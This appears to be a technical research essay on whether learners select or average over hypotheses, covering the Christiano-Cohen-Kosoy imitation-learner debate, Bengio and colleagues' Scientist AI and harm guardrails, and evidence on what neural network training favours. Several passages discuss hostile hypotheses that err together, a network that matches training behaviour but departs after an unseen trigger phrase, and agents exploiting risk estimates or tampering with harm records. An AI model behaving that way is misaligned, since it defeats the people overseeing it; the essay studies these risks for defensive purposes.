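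Christiano replied that a theorem would need to establish the early phase, since the argument now depended mostly on it. He also thought the ratio might be enormous. If hypotheses take a trillion bits to describe, it would be unsurprising for the intended one to take 100 bits more than a hostile one, and asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions is infeasible. Cohen's best guess was that the intended hypothesis would have the shorter description.

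Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when hostile hypotheses would err. The danger in a mixture is that they all err at once, but a learner that can ask the demonstrator then needs only one answer to refute them all. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same important moments, because no single hypothesis gains by helping to exhaust the demonstrator's patience. Christiano objected that a competent hypothesis would avoid erring when the learner was almost certain to ask. This seems right if such hypotheses can predict when the learner will ask, in which case Cohen's argument gives little reassurance.

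### Kosoy's threshold

Vanessa Kosoy proposed in the same discussion that the learner ignore some dissenting hypotheses. Suppose that hostile hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and that the truth has a prior weight of at least d. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below d. Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The learner outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1, outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 0, and otherwise asks.

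With ε = 0.05, a learner whose hypotheses split 0.60 to 0.40 acts without asking, because removing every hostile hypothesis could not reverse the majority. If they split 0.52 to 0.48, it asks. An answer of 1 then refutes the larger group and leaves a total weight of 0.48. The learner does not scale the surviving weights back up to 1, so the margin ε becomes a larger share of the total as the total falls. Once the total is no more than ε, the learner asks whenever its hypotheses disagree.

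It is easy to count the questions if every hypothesis is deterministic. While the total is well above ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer refutes about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) questions, the total is close to ε. Each later answer refutes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis weighs at least d, so about ε/d more questions are enough. For d = 2⁻²⁰ the approximate numbers are:

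| Limit on hostile weight, ε | Questions that halve the total | Later questions, ε/d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 1,024 | 1,034 |
| 2⁻⁵ | 5 | 32,768 | 32,773 |

A learner that asked a question whenever any hypothesis disagreed might need about a million questions. Kosoy's rule saves almost no questions in Christiano's example, because the hostile hypotheses have nearly all the weight and ε/d is close to N.

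The rule depends on strong assumptions. Someone has to know ε and d, which Kosoy says is not easy, and following a majority of non-hostile hypotheses has to be safe. A commenter pointed out that a series of actions could be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis. Asking has to be safe too, and Christiano worried that many AI systems might stop and wait for people at the same time.

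Christiano accepted the count for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, he expected something like (ε/d)², because a hostile hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. He still gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy suggested reducing the ratio by changing the prior. Her prior draws a program from the universal prior and passes its output through a random automaton, a simple machine that may have many states. The automaton can pick out the learner's data, so simulators gain little from shortening that part of the description. Christiano found this approach frightening because attackers could exploit any gap that remained.

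Computation is another problem. Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, and thought efficient systems would run one hypothesis most of the time. Checking the rivals as well could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/d, which is 32 in the second row of the table and 1,024 in the third.

Participants in the discussion also doubted whether gradient descent could supply a list of leading hypotheses. One suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise to the training. Another replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake. A third idea was to train a single network on artificial worlds, rewarding it for good predictions and for abstaining when unsure. Someone objected that nothing guarantees the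 trained network will pursue that reward. The imitation learner, by contrast, has an explicit list of hypotheses, and if the true hypothesis is on the list, it can block any action.

### Training a network to average

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would approximate an average over hypotheses without listing them all. It is meant to explain data and answer questions, but not to pursue goals.

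They begin with a problem in ordinary training. Suppose that two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a proposed action will cause harm. If both have equal weight and that one gives harm a probability of one, averaging gives it a probability of one half. But standard training objectives do not penalize a learner for putting all its belief in the explanation that predicts no harm. The learner may then approve the action with complete confidence, although the data do not favor that explanation over the other. This argument shows what the objectives permit, but it does not establish that trained networks actually commit to one explanation in this way.

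Scientist AI would use two networks. The first proposes theories, ideally in proportion to their posterior weights. Its training objectives reward it for covering all plausible theories, so it should not settle on a single good one. The second answers questions by approximating the average of the theories' predictions, and can train on data that the theories generate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. It is not yet known whether the methods scale up.

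### An upper limit on the probability of harm

Averaging the predictions of several theories can still hide a correct warning. If ten theories are equally plausible, nine predict no harm, and one gives harm a probability of 90%, the average is 9%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies guardrails that use the most pessimistic plausible theory.

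For independent observations from one source, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. If the true theory is on the list and the theories are all distinct, the chosen theory eventually gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does. This is because once the true theory has the highest posterior weight, another theory can match its product only if it gives harm at least as high a probability. The theorem does not determine how many observations this takes.

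For dependent data, they adapt the imitation learner's rule for keeping hypotheses. If the truth has prior weight w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives,

at every step and for every action under consideration. This follows from the earlier argument that the truth probably never leaves the kept set.

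The limit can take a lot of computation. With α at about 10⁻⁸, as for the 20-bit truth above, and half the posterior weight on the leading theory, there may be as many as 73 million theories to check before each action. The limit may also be far too cautious. Some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions, and if a guardrail always blocks those actions, the evidence against those theories is never collected.

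Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and tries to collect reward, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. A hidden string of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possibilities, determines the average rewards. With α near 1, the guardrail relied on little more than the selected theory, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the pessimistic rule in practice, though a game with 1,024 simple theories is very different from the setting that motivated the rule.

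The threshold also matters. An agent that takes a 10% risk of dying at every step has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps, so a guardrail that judges one action at a time can approve a disastrous sequence.

Keeping several theories also helps guard against tampering with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether someone records it. Their predictions agree until the recording system fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them, and a method that selects one theory might choose either. For small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

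### When the posterior is a trained network

All these limits assume exact posterior weights, but a practical system would estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with how to keep an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The original question about selection also returns, because a network that outputs averages is itself one setting of its weights, and many settings might output the same averages in training but differ elsewhere.

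In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is unlikely to find a dangerous setting. Their predictor learns from data that distinguish facts from what people say. A web page that asserts X enters the data as "someone wrote X", and the predictor has to infer whether X is true. This should keep it from simply imitating people.

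Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may never favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its forecasts. It may still penalise a forecast for differing from the posterior. This requirement rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of the predictor's forecasts, and even choosing between saved versions of the network by how well they perform after release.

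A guardrail then compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm with and without the release of an answer, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Log-odds are sensitive to small probabilities: a rise from 0.1% to 3% counts about as much as one from 50% to 97%. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers together raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount. Their theorem is

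probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C limits the factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, because a share that is at most C × R in every band is also at most C × R overall. If R were 10⁻¹² and C a million, that probability would be at most one in a million. The bound is easy to prove, but it is hard to show that C × R is small.

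For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure depends heavily on that assumption, though, because one fault could make a network underestimate the same kind of harm in every conversation. The share of predictors that make all the errors might then be much closer to 1%.

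The argument about C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. No one can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random initialisation almost never produces a network with low loss, so the bands that matter most are the hardest to sample. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's weights could still contain a hidden goal-directed process, but argue that it would need the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

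The theorem measures danger using the exact posterior, not the real world. A separate condition is that a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. Even meeting this condition would not help if the posterior were badly wrong. If hostile hypotheses outweighed the truth by the 100 bits that Christiano feared, a predictor could report the posterior perfectly, pass the test and still miss the harm. With the same 100-bit gap, the imitation learner would be guaranteed to keep the truth on its list only if α were below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

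## Whether a trained network selects, averages or does both

In the 2021 discussion of the imitation learner, Evan Hubinger suggested that gradient descent in effect finds the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight under something like a simplicity prior. Vanessa Kosoy denied that gradient descent and Bayesian inference are sharply distinct, and argued that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference, in the sense that one can bound the number of examples it needs in terms of some rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but did not agree that this implies it has error bounds.

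Whether a trained network selects or averages depends partly on what counts as a hypothesis. Training produces one setting of the weights, so if each setting is a hypothesis, training always selects. But many settings can compute the same function. If the hypotheses are functions, a search may favour those that the most settings compute, much as an average over settings does. The function may also take a weighted average of the predictions from several explanations of its input, and then a network with a single setting of its weights averages each time it runs.

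### Many programs for one function

The same issue arises for computer programs. Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple something is by the length of its shortest program. Nate Soares argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022) that having many programs is another way to be simple. A program that draws a room, for example, has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, and recording that choice makes it longer. But any corner of the room would do, so there are several programs of about the same length. Soares therefore adds up the weights of all the programs for a function and defines its complexity as

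log₂(1 / Σ 2^(−length)), summing over all programs that compute it.

Two 17-bit programs then count the same as one 16-bit program, just as the weights of a hypothesis's variants add up in a mixture.

For any finite string x, the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints x differs from log₂(1/P(x)) by at most a constant. Here P(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints x when its program is a stream of random bits. Leonid Levin proved this result, the coding theorem, in 1974, and Leon Lang's *The Coding Theorem* (2025) gives an elementary proof. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x), so K(x) is at least log₂(1/P(x)). The theorem adds that K(x) is at most log₂(1/P(x)) + c, where c depends on the machine but not on x.

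To prove this, run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, for each string, of the weights of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever the total for x reaches one or more new powers of ½, take the largest of them, 2^(−k), and give x a codeword of k+1 bits. If k₀ is the smallest k that x ever reaches, its codewords use up at most

2^(−k₀−1) + 2^(−k₀−2) + … = 2^(−k₀) ≤ P(x)

of the space that the Kraft inequality allows. The values P(x) sum to at most 1, so there is room for every codeword. A receiver can decode a codeword by repeating the whole procedure until it hands out that codeword. The decoder has a fixed length, and the shortest codeword for x has at most log₂(1/P(x)) + 2 bits, so together they make a program of the required length.

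The constant can still matter. If it is 10 bits, as Soares supposes for illustration, the longer programs for a string could together have up to about a thousand times the weight of the shortest one. A one-bit difference is enough to change which hypothesis a learner selects.

The proof also depends on recognising when a program has printed x. If the hypotheses are functions with infinitely many possible inputs, no algorithm can check in general whether a program computes a given function. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that the theorem probably fails in that case, so a function might have a large total weight even if no short program computes it. A network's answers to a fixed list of questions form a finite string, but a network with random weights is not a universal machine, so the theorem does not cover it directly. The same essay treats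 random weights as analogous to a random program. How close the analogy is depends on whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating.

### Getting the bits back

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp found a way to recover the bits that a two-part code wastes when many hypotheses fit equally well. If 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight and fit the data equally well, the sender can use ten bits of another message to choose which one to name. The receiver decodes the data, works out which 1,024 hypotheses the sender was choosing among, and reads the ten bits from the choice. Because naming the hypothesis also sends those ten bits, its net length is ten bits shorter.

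In general, a sender who picks hypothesis h with probability q(h) gets back log₂(1/q(h)) bits. The expected net length is

Σ q(h) [ log₂(1/w(h)) + log₂(1/h(x)) − log₂(1/q(h)) ].

If q is the posterior, q(h) equals w(h)h(x)/m(x), and every bracket equals log₂(1/m(x)), the length of the mixture code. For the hundred coin tosses, a sender who draws one of the three coins from the posterior uses 99.7 bits on average and gets 1.1 back, for a net length of 98.6 bits, the same as the mixture code.

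For a neural network, q can be a distribution over weight settings around the trained one. Shaw and colleagues call the resulting code a variational code. They prove that, if the priors are flexible enough to describe any computable function efficiently, the best variational code is no longer than the best two-part code and no shorter than the mixture, up to constants. In a variational code, a weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions takes few bits to describe. A sender who names a single setting of the weights can get close to the mixture's length by using only enough bits to specify the region around it.

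### The learning coefficient

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* turns this idea into a theorem about two-part codes. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions that the network can express. For each distribution on the grid, let V(ε) be the share of parameter space in which the network's distribution lies within ε of it in relative entropy. The part of the code that names a distribution has length log(1/V(ε)), so it is shorter for distributions that occupy more of the parameter space.

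Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the size of this share when ε is small:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. With n observations, the grid should have a tolerance of about 1/n. The data then take only a bounded number of extra bits to encode, and a finer grid would draw distinctions that n observations cannot support. Setting ε to a constant divided by n gives the code's total excess over a code based on the truth:

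λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

In a regular model with d parameters, the relative entropy grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. The near-optimal region is then an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ is d/2, which gives the usual (d/2) ln n term for smooth families. Neural networks have redundant parameters, which make the region larger and λ smaller.

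Two parameters are enough to see the effect. Let each lie between −1 and 1, and suppose for simplicity that the relative entropy is the squared distance of the relevant quantity from its true value, which is zero. For a million observations and a tolerance of one in a million, the code lengths are:

| What the predictions depend on | Near-optimal region | λ | Share of parameter space | Bits to name it |
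|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters separately | a small disc | 1 | 0.0000008 | 20.3 |
| The first parameter only | a thin strip | 1/2 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| The product of the two | a thin cross | 1/2 | 0.008 | 7.0 |

The product is the simplest case of two layers whose weights multiply. It is zero if either parameter is zero. This gives the cross a multiplicity of 2, which accounts for most of the three bits it saves compared with the strip. If the true product were 0.5, the near-optimal region would be a pair of curved strips with a multiplicity of 1. The network's complexity therefore depends on what it has to learn.

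The mixture code has the same leading term. Parameters within about 1/n of the truth add about one nat to the code length over n observations, and they make up a share V(1/n) of the prior. The mixture therefore gives the data at least roughly V(1/n)/e times their true probability, so its excess length is at most about λ ln n. Watanabe proved that λ ln n is the leading term for Bayesian learning and that the prediction error falls as λ/n. So if the two-part code bases its parameter description length on volume, the gap between selection and averaging does not grow in proportion to ln n.

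This is only partly reassuring. The theorem assumes independent data and a realizable problem, and it proves that a good code exists but not that training finds the distribution the code would choose. A hostile function that occupied a large volume would also have a short description.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also compared how far they could compress Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters with estimates of the learning coefficient, λ. Their theory predicts that keeping the loss within a tolerance ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, where d is the number of parameters. To compress the models, they rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. To estimate λ, they sampled settings near the trained weights and measured how much higher the loss was on average.

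Over a large part of training, the number of grid values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, and the fits explained 98% of the variation. This is encouraging for the estimates, but both quantities rise during training, and steadily rising quantities often correlate strongly. The theory predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, rises linearly with λ, so the linear fit to the number of grid values may hold only over a limited range. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true coefficients.

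### Does training sample by volume?

Volume matters for learning only if training tends to end in large regions of weight space. The strongest form of the volume hypothesis is that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. The probability of learning any given function that fits the data would then be proportional to the volume of the weight settings that compute it.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of data. One of their tasks was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images until it made no errors, recorded its answers on 100 other images, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave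 the same 100 answers. About 10³⁰ functions are possible, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 answers wrong.

For the Bayesian side, the ideal method was to draw random weights and keep only the networks that fitted the training images. Almost no random network fits them, so they instead drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

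The two samples were very similar. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Functions found using the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation to gradient descent itself, accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Mingard and colleagues saw similar agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional and recurrent networks, and on clothing images, film reviews and radar data.

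If training does sample from the posterior, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, which is neither selection nor averaging. After the hundred coin tosses, a sampler would predict with the fair coin 19.5% of the time and with the 0.7 coin 7.6% of the time. If the 0.6 coin is the true one, the sampler's expected squared error on the next toss is 0.0054, compared with 0.0003 for averaging and zero for selection, which uses the 0.6 coin.

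In the worst cases, however, sampling makes far fewer mistakes than selection. Suppose every hypothesis makes definite predictions and the learner draws a new one from the posterior after each observation. If the symbol a comes next, the chance of a mistake is 1 − m(a|x), which is at most ln(1/m(a|x)). These logarithms add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth, so the expected number of mistakes is also at most ln(1/w). In the earlier example with 1,024 hypotheses that each fail at a different step, sampling makes about 6.5 mistakes on average, whereas selection with an unlucky ranking makes 1,023.

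A deployed network, though, is usually a single draw from the posterior that isn't redrawn after each observation. If hostile functions have two thirds of the posterior probability, the draw has a two-thirds chance of being hostile, and no other hypothesis would then moderate its predictions.

The experiments also give little evidence about rare behaviour. Two networks that agree on 100 images may respond very differently to something absent from all of them. The tasks had only two possible answers, and the Gaussian process is an approximation for networks of finite width. Mingard and colleagues report smaller differences that depend on choices such as batch size and optimiser, and they present the Bayesian picture only as a first approximation.

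### Which functions have the volume

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a network small enough to examine the prior directly. Its seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, and it can compute any of the 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of them. They drew random weights 100 million times and measured the complexity K of each resulting function by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers.

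With a moderate spread of initial weights, the probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the network was about equally likely to produce each level of complexity. With weights spread eight times as widely, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network mostly produced those.

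They then trained both networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors. When the target was very complex, both did badly. In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well the best functions at that level would fit the data. These predictions matched the main trends in the networks trained with SGD.

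This is good evidence that the architecture and initial weights supply much of the prior, at least in small networks. It also gives a reason for caution. The function that the more strongly biased network found most often fitted all the training data but was typically simpler than the target, because half of the inputs were not enough to correct the network's preference for simplicity.

Other evidence limits the Bayesian picture. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strongest form of the volume hypothesis probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable added noise would in theory sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the same problem, and its distribution also differs from the posterior over small regions of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026)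 finds that the optimiser's biases dominate when data are scarce, and that the effect of volume emerges as the data increase. That may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. If the pattern also holds for large models, volume would be a poorer predictor of what they learn from only a few examples.

### Short solutions that training misses

When Shaw and colleagues penalised long programs, training missed the simple solution by a wide margin. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One network used the ordinary loss, and another used the penalty, a variational code length. For comparison, they started a third from weights compiled from a hand-written program. All three classified every training string correctly.

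| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy at unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Code length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The second network's description, whose length training was supposed to minimise, ended up more than 3,000 times as long as necessary. The network also did little better than guessing on strings of unfamiliar length. In a simpler network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the prior, which training could adjust. The compiled solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, so that weights clustered around a few values and took few bits to describe, but training from random weights merged the peaks into one.

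The result from Shaw and colleagues does not directly contradict the experiments on volume. Those experiments compared SGD with the prior that random initial weights imply, whereas Shaw and colleagues wrote a different prior into the loss. The compiled solution may occupy a tiny part of the space that random weights cover, in which case a sampler that followed volume would miss it too. The result does undermine the hope that one can choose a network's prior simply by adding a description length to its loss. It also weakens Hubinger's comparison with selection, because the search ended far from the best setting.

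### Measuring what training writes into a network

A prequential code, in which the network codes each block of labels before training on it, can measure a network's complexity without a prior over its weights. Yang and colleagues define the prequential regret, R = L_preq − L_final, as the total length of this code minus the code length of the same labels under the final network. Computing it requires only the training data.

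They show that the regret limits how much information the final weights contain about the labels. Let T describe the training procedure, so that T(θ|X) is the probability of ending with weights θ when only the inputs X are known, and T(θ|X,Y) is the probability once the labels Y are known as well. By Bayes' rule,

T(θ|X,Y) / T(θ|X) = T(Y|X,θ) / P(Y|X),

where P is the true distribution of the labels. Now assume that the final network gives the training labels at least the probability T(Y|X,θ), which is how probable they would be to someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

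R ≥ log( T(θ|X,Y) / T(θ|X) ) + log( P(Y|X) / P_preq(Y|X) ),

where P_preq is the probability that the prequential code gives the labels. On average, neither term on the right is negative. The first is the net length of the weights under a bits-back code. If training is random and many settings would have served equally well, the choice among them adds nothing to this length. The regret thus limits the information that training has taken from the labels, however many digits the weights have.

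Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error, compared with 0.72 for the best rival measure and 0.08 for an estimate of the information in the weights alone. They found similarly strong correlations for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Three of those networks had a negative regret, but they fit fewer than a quarter of their training images.

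Some of this success comes from how the measure works. A prequential code tests each intermediate network on images it has not yet seen, so the regret already reflects how well the network generalised earlier in training, which very likely helps to predict the final gap. The assumption about T(Y|X,θ) also cannot be checked directly for real networks, and Yang and colleagues expect it to fail when a network underfits or memorises its labels too completely.

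Memorisation shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 coin-flip labels. No predictor can code them in fewer than 10,000 bits on average, but a network that has memorised them needs almost none, so the regret is about 10,000 bits or more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new examples instead of its loss on the training set. Their measure therefore counts only the information that helps with new data from the same source. It is about zero for a network that gives each new label a probability of one half, because that network needs 10,000 bits for 10,000 new labels.

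Neither measure is likely to reveal a hostile hypothesis. Donoway and colleagues point out that what a network learns about rare inputs contributes little to their measure. If the network would otherwise give each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of one half, a rule that affects one input in a million could save at most a millionth of a bit per example. The rule might still matter a great deal to someone who relied on the network for that input.

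### One network that averages in its context

A network can also average over hypotheses with its weights fixed. Language models read a sequence and predict how it continues, and the sequence so far often gives clues about where it came from. These clues form the network's context. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random, with source h having frequency π(h). If the network gives a sequence x the probability q(x), its expected loss is

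Σ π(h) Σ h(x) ln(1/q(x)) = Σ m(x) ln(1/q(x)), where m(x) = Σ π(h) h(x).

The right-hand side equals the entropy of m plus the relative entropy of m from q. The entropy does not depend on the network, and the relative entropy is zero only when q equals m. The best possible network therefore makes the same predictions as the mixture, which weights each source's prediction by that source's posterior probability given the sequence so far. Training does not require a list of the sources or an explicit instruction to apply Bayes' rule.

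For example, suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair coin, a quarter from the 0.6 coin and a quarter from the 0.7 coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the best network gives heads a probability of 0.588, just as averaging did. Training has selected one setting of the weights, but the network's predictions still average over the three coins. With a different sequence, the same weights would give a different posterior.

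The network thus depends on two priors. The frequencies in the training data determine how it should weigh the sources within a sequence, while the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser influence which weights training finds. Solomonoff's bound applies to the first prior, so on a new sequence from source h, the ideal network's cumulative error is at most ln(1/π(h)), even though its weights no longer change. If it has trained on the 1,024 sources that each switch from 1s to 0s at a different step or never switch, its total error on an endless run of 1s is only 1.29, the same as for averaging.

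In practice, averaging may improve a network's predictions only slightly. In the coin example, a network that ignored the context and always gave heads its overall probability of 0.575 would need about 98 bits per hundred tosses, at most about 2.1 more than the best network. If keeping track of the coins takes a lot of machinery, training might stop at the cruder rule or take a long time to improve on it.

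Experiments suggest that networks can learn to average over very broad classes of sources. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on the output of random programs, aiming to approximate Solomonoff's predictor in a single network. They concluded that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction. The theoretical optimum is a mixture over programs, which a network of limited size can only approximate.

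What a network averages over can also change during training. In *Dynamics of transient structure in in-context linear regression transformers* (2025), Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from the examples in each sequence. The relationships used in training came from a finite list. A transformer can do well by averaging over that list alone, or it can use ridge regression, which amounts to averaging over all linear relationships with a Gaussian prior. When the list was of intermediate length, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in the listed relationships.

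Carroll and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they measured with the learning coefficient. After n observations, a region of parameter space with average loss L and learning coefficient λ has a posterior weight of roughly exp(−nL − λ ln n). If the specialised solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient higher by 100, the general solution has more weight until about 1.4 million observations, and the specialised solution has more after that. The formula describes how a posterior changes as data accumulate, whereas the experiment followed networks through training, so the explanation is partly an analogy.

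Both solutions average within each sequence, so the change was in how they weight the relationships. The specialised solution gives every relationship off the list a weight of zero, so its predictions are better for relationships on the list and worse for most others. More training on the same list only favours the specialised solution further.

As in the Scientist AI proposal, matching the average in training does not guarantee a safe network. A hostile setting of the weights could match the average throughout training, then depart from it after a phrase that never occurs in training. Whether training would find such a setting depends on its volume in weight space and on which settings the optimiser tends to reach.

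## Whether the selected hypothesis settles down

A learner that keeps selecting a hypothesis as data arrive may change its choice many times. Three claims about such a learner are easy to confuse: that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, that its choice eventually stops changing (stabilisation), and that it ends up with the true hypothesis. Poland and Hutter's error bounds prove the first for any realizable problem, but not the other two.

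A learner can also settle on a false hypothesis permanently. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true source produces only 0s and has prior weight 1/8. Suppose the only rival has weight 7/8 and assigns probability 2^(−t) to a 1 at step t, whatever came before. The rival then assigns an endless run of 0s the probability ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, which is about 0.289. Its weight times its probability never falls below 0.25, while the same product for the true hypothesis stays at 0.125, so the rival stays selected forever. This hardly affects the predictions, because the rival's probability of a 1 is below 1/1000 by step 10, and its squared error over the whole sequence adds up to 2/3.

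### Choices that never settle

The predictions from static and dynamic selection converge whether or not the selected hypothesis settles down. Poland and Hutter also describe a hybrid predictor, which needs the selected hypothesis to settle down in order to converge. Like dynamic selection, it searches again for each possible next symbol, but it leaves out the prior weights. If selection picks h* after x and h′ after xa, the hybrid probability of a is h′(xa)/h*(x).

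Suppose a fair-coin hypothesis has weight 2/3 and a rival has weight 1/3. The rival gives probability 1 to the first symbol being a 1 and makes every later symbol a fair toss. If the first symbol is a 1, the rival has given it twice the probability that the fair coin did, which exactly cancels the rival's smaller weight. The two hypotheses then stay tied because they assign the same probabilities to all later symbols. If the learner chooses the fair coin after an even number of symbols and the rival after an odd number, static and dynamic selection predict 1/2 at every step, but the hybrid predictor alternates between 1 and 1/4.

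When selection moves from g to h at a tie, w(g)g(x) equals w(h)h(x), so the hybrid value is w(g)/w(h) times h's prediction. In this example, that factor is 2 in one direction and 1/2 in the other. Breaking ties in favour of the larger prior weight fixes this example, but Poland and Hutter give two other examples in which the selected hypothesis keeps changing without any ties.

In one of them, the symbols are independent and both hypotheses assign a higher and higher probability to a 1. The table shows what happens if only 1s occur, which has a probability of about 47% under the true hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the rival hypothesis divided by its probability under the true one.

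| Step | Probability of a 0, true hypothesis | Probability of a 0, rival | Likelihood ratio after the step | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.667 | true |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.778 | rival |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 0.726 | true |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 0.750 | rival |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 0.738 | true |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 0.744 | rival |

The ratio converges to about 0.742, alternating between values below and above it. If the prior weights are in exactly that ratio, about 0.426 for the truth and 0.574 for the rival, the selected hypothesis changes at every step forever. By step 20, the hypotheses differ only in whether the probability of a 0 is one in a million or one in two million.

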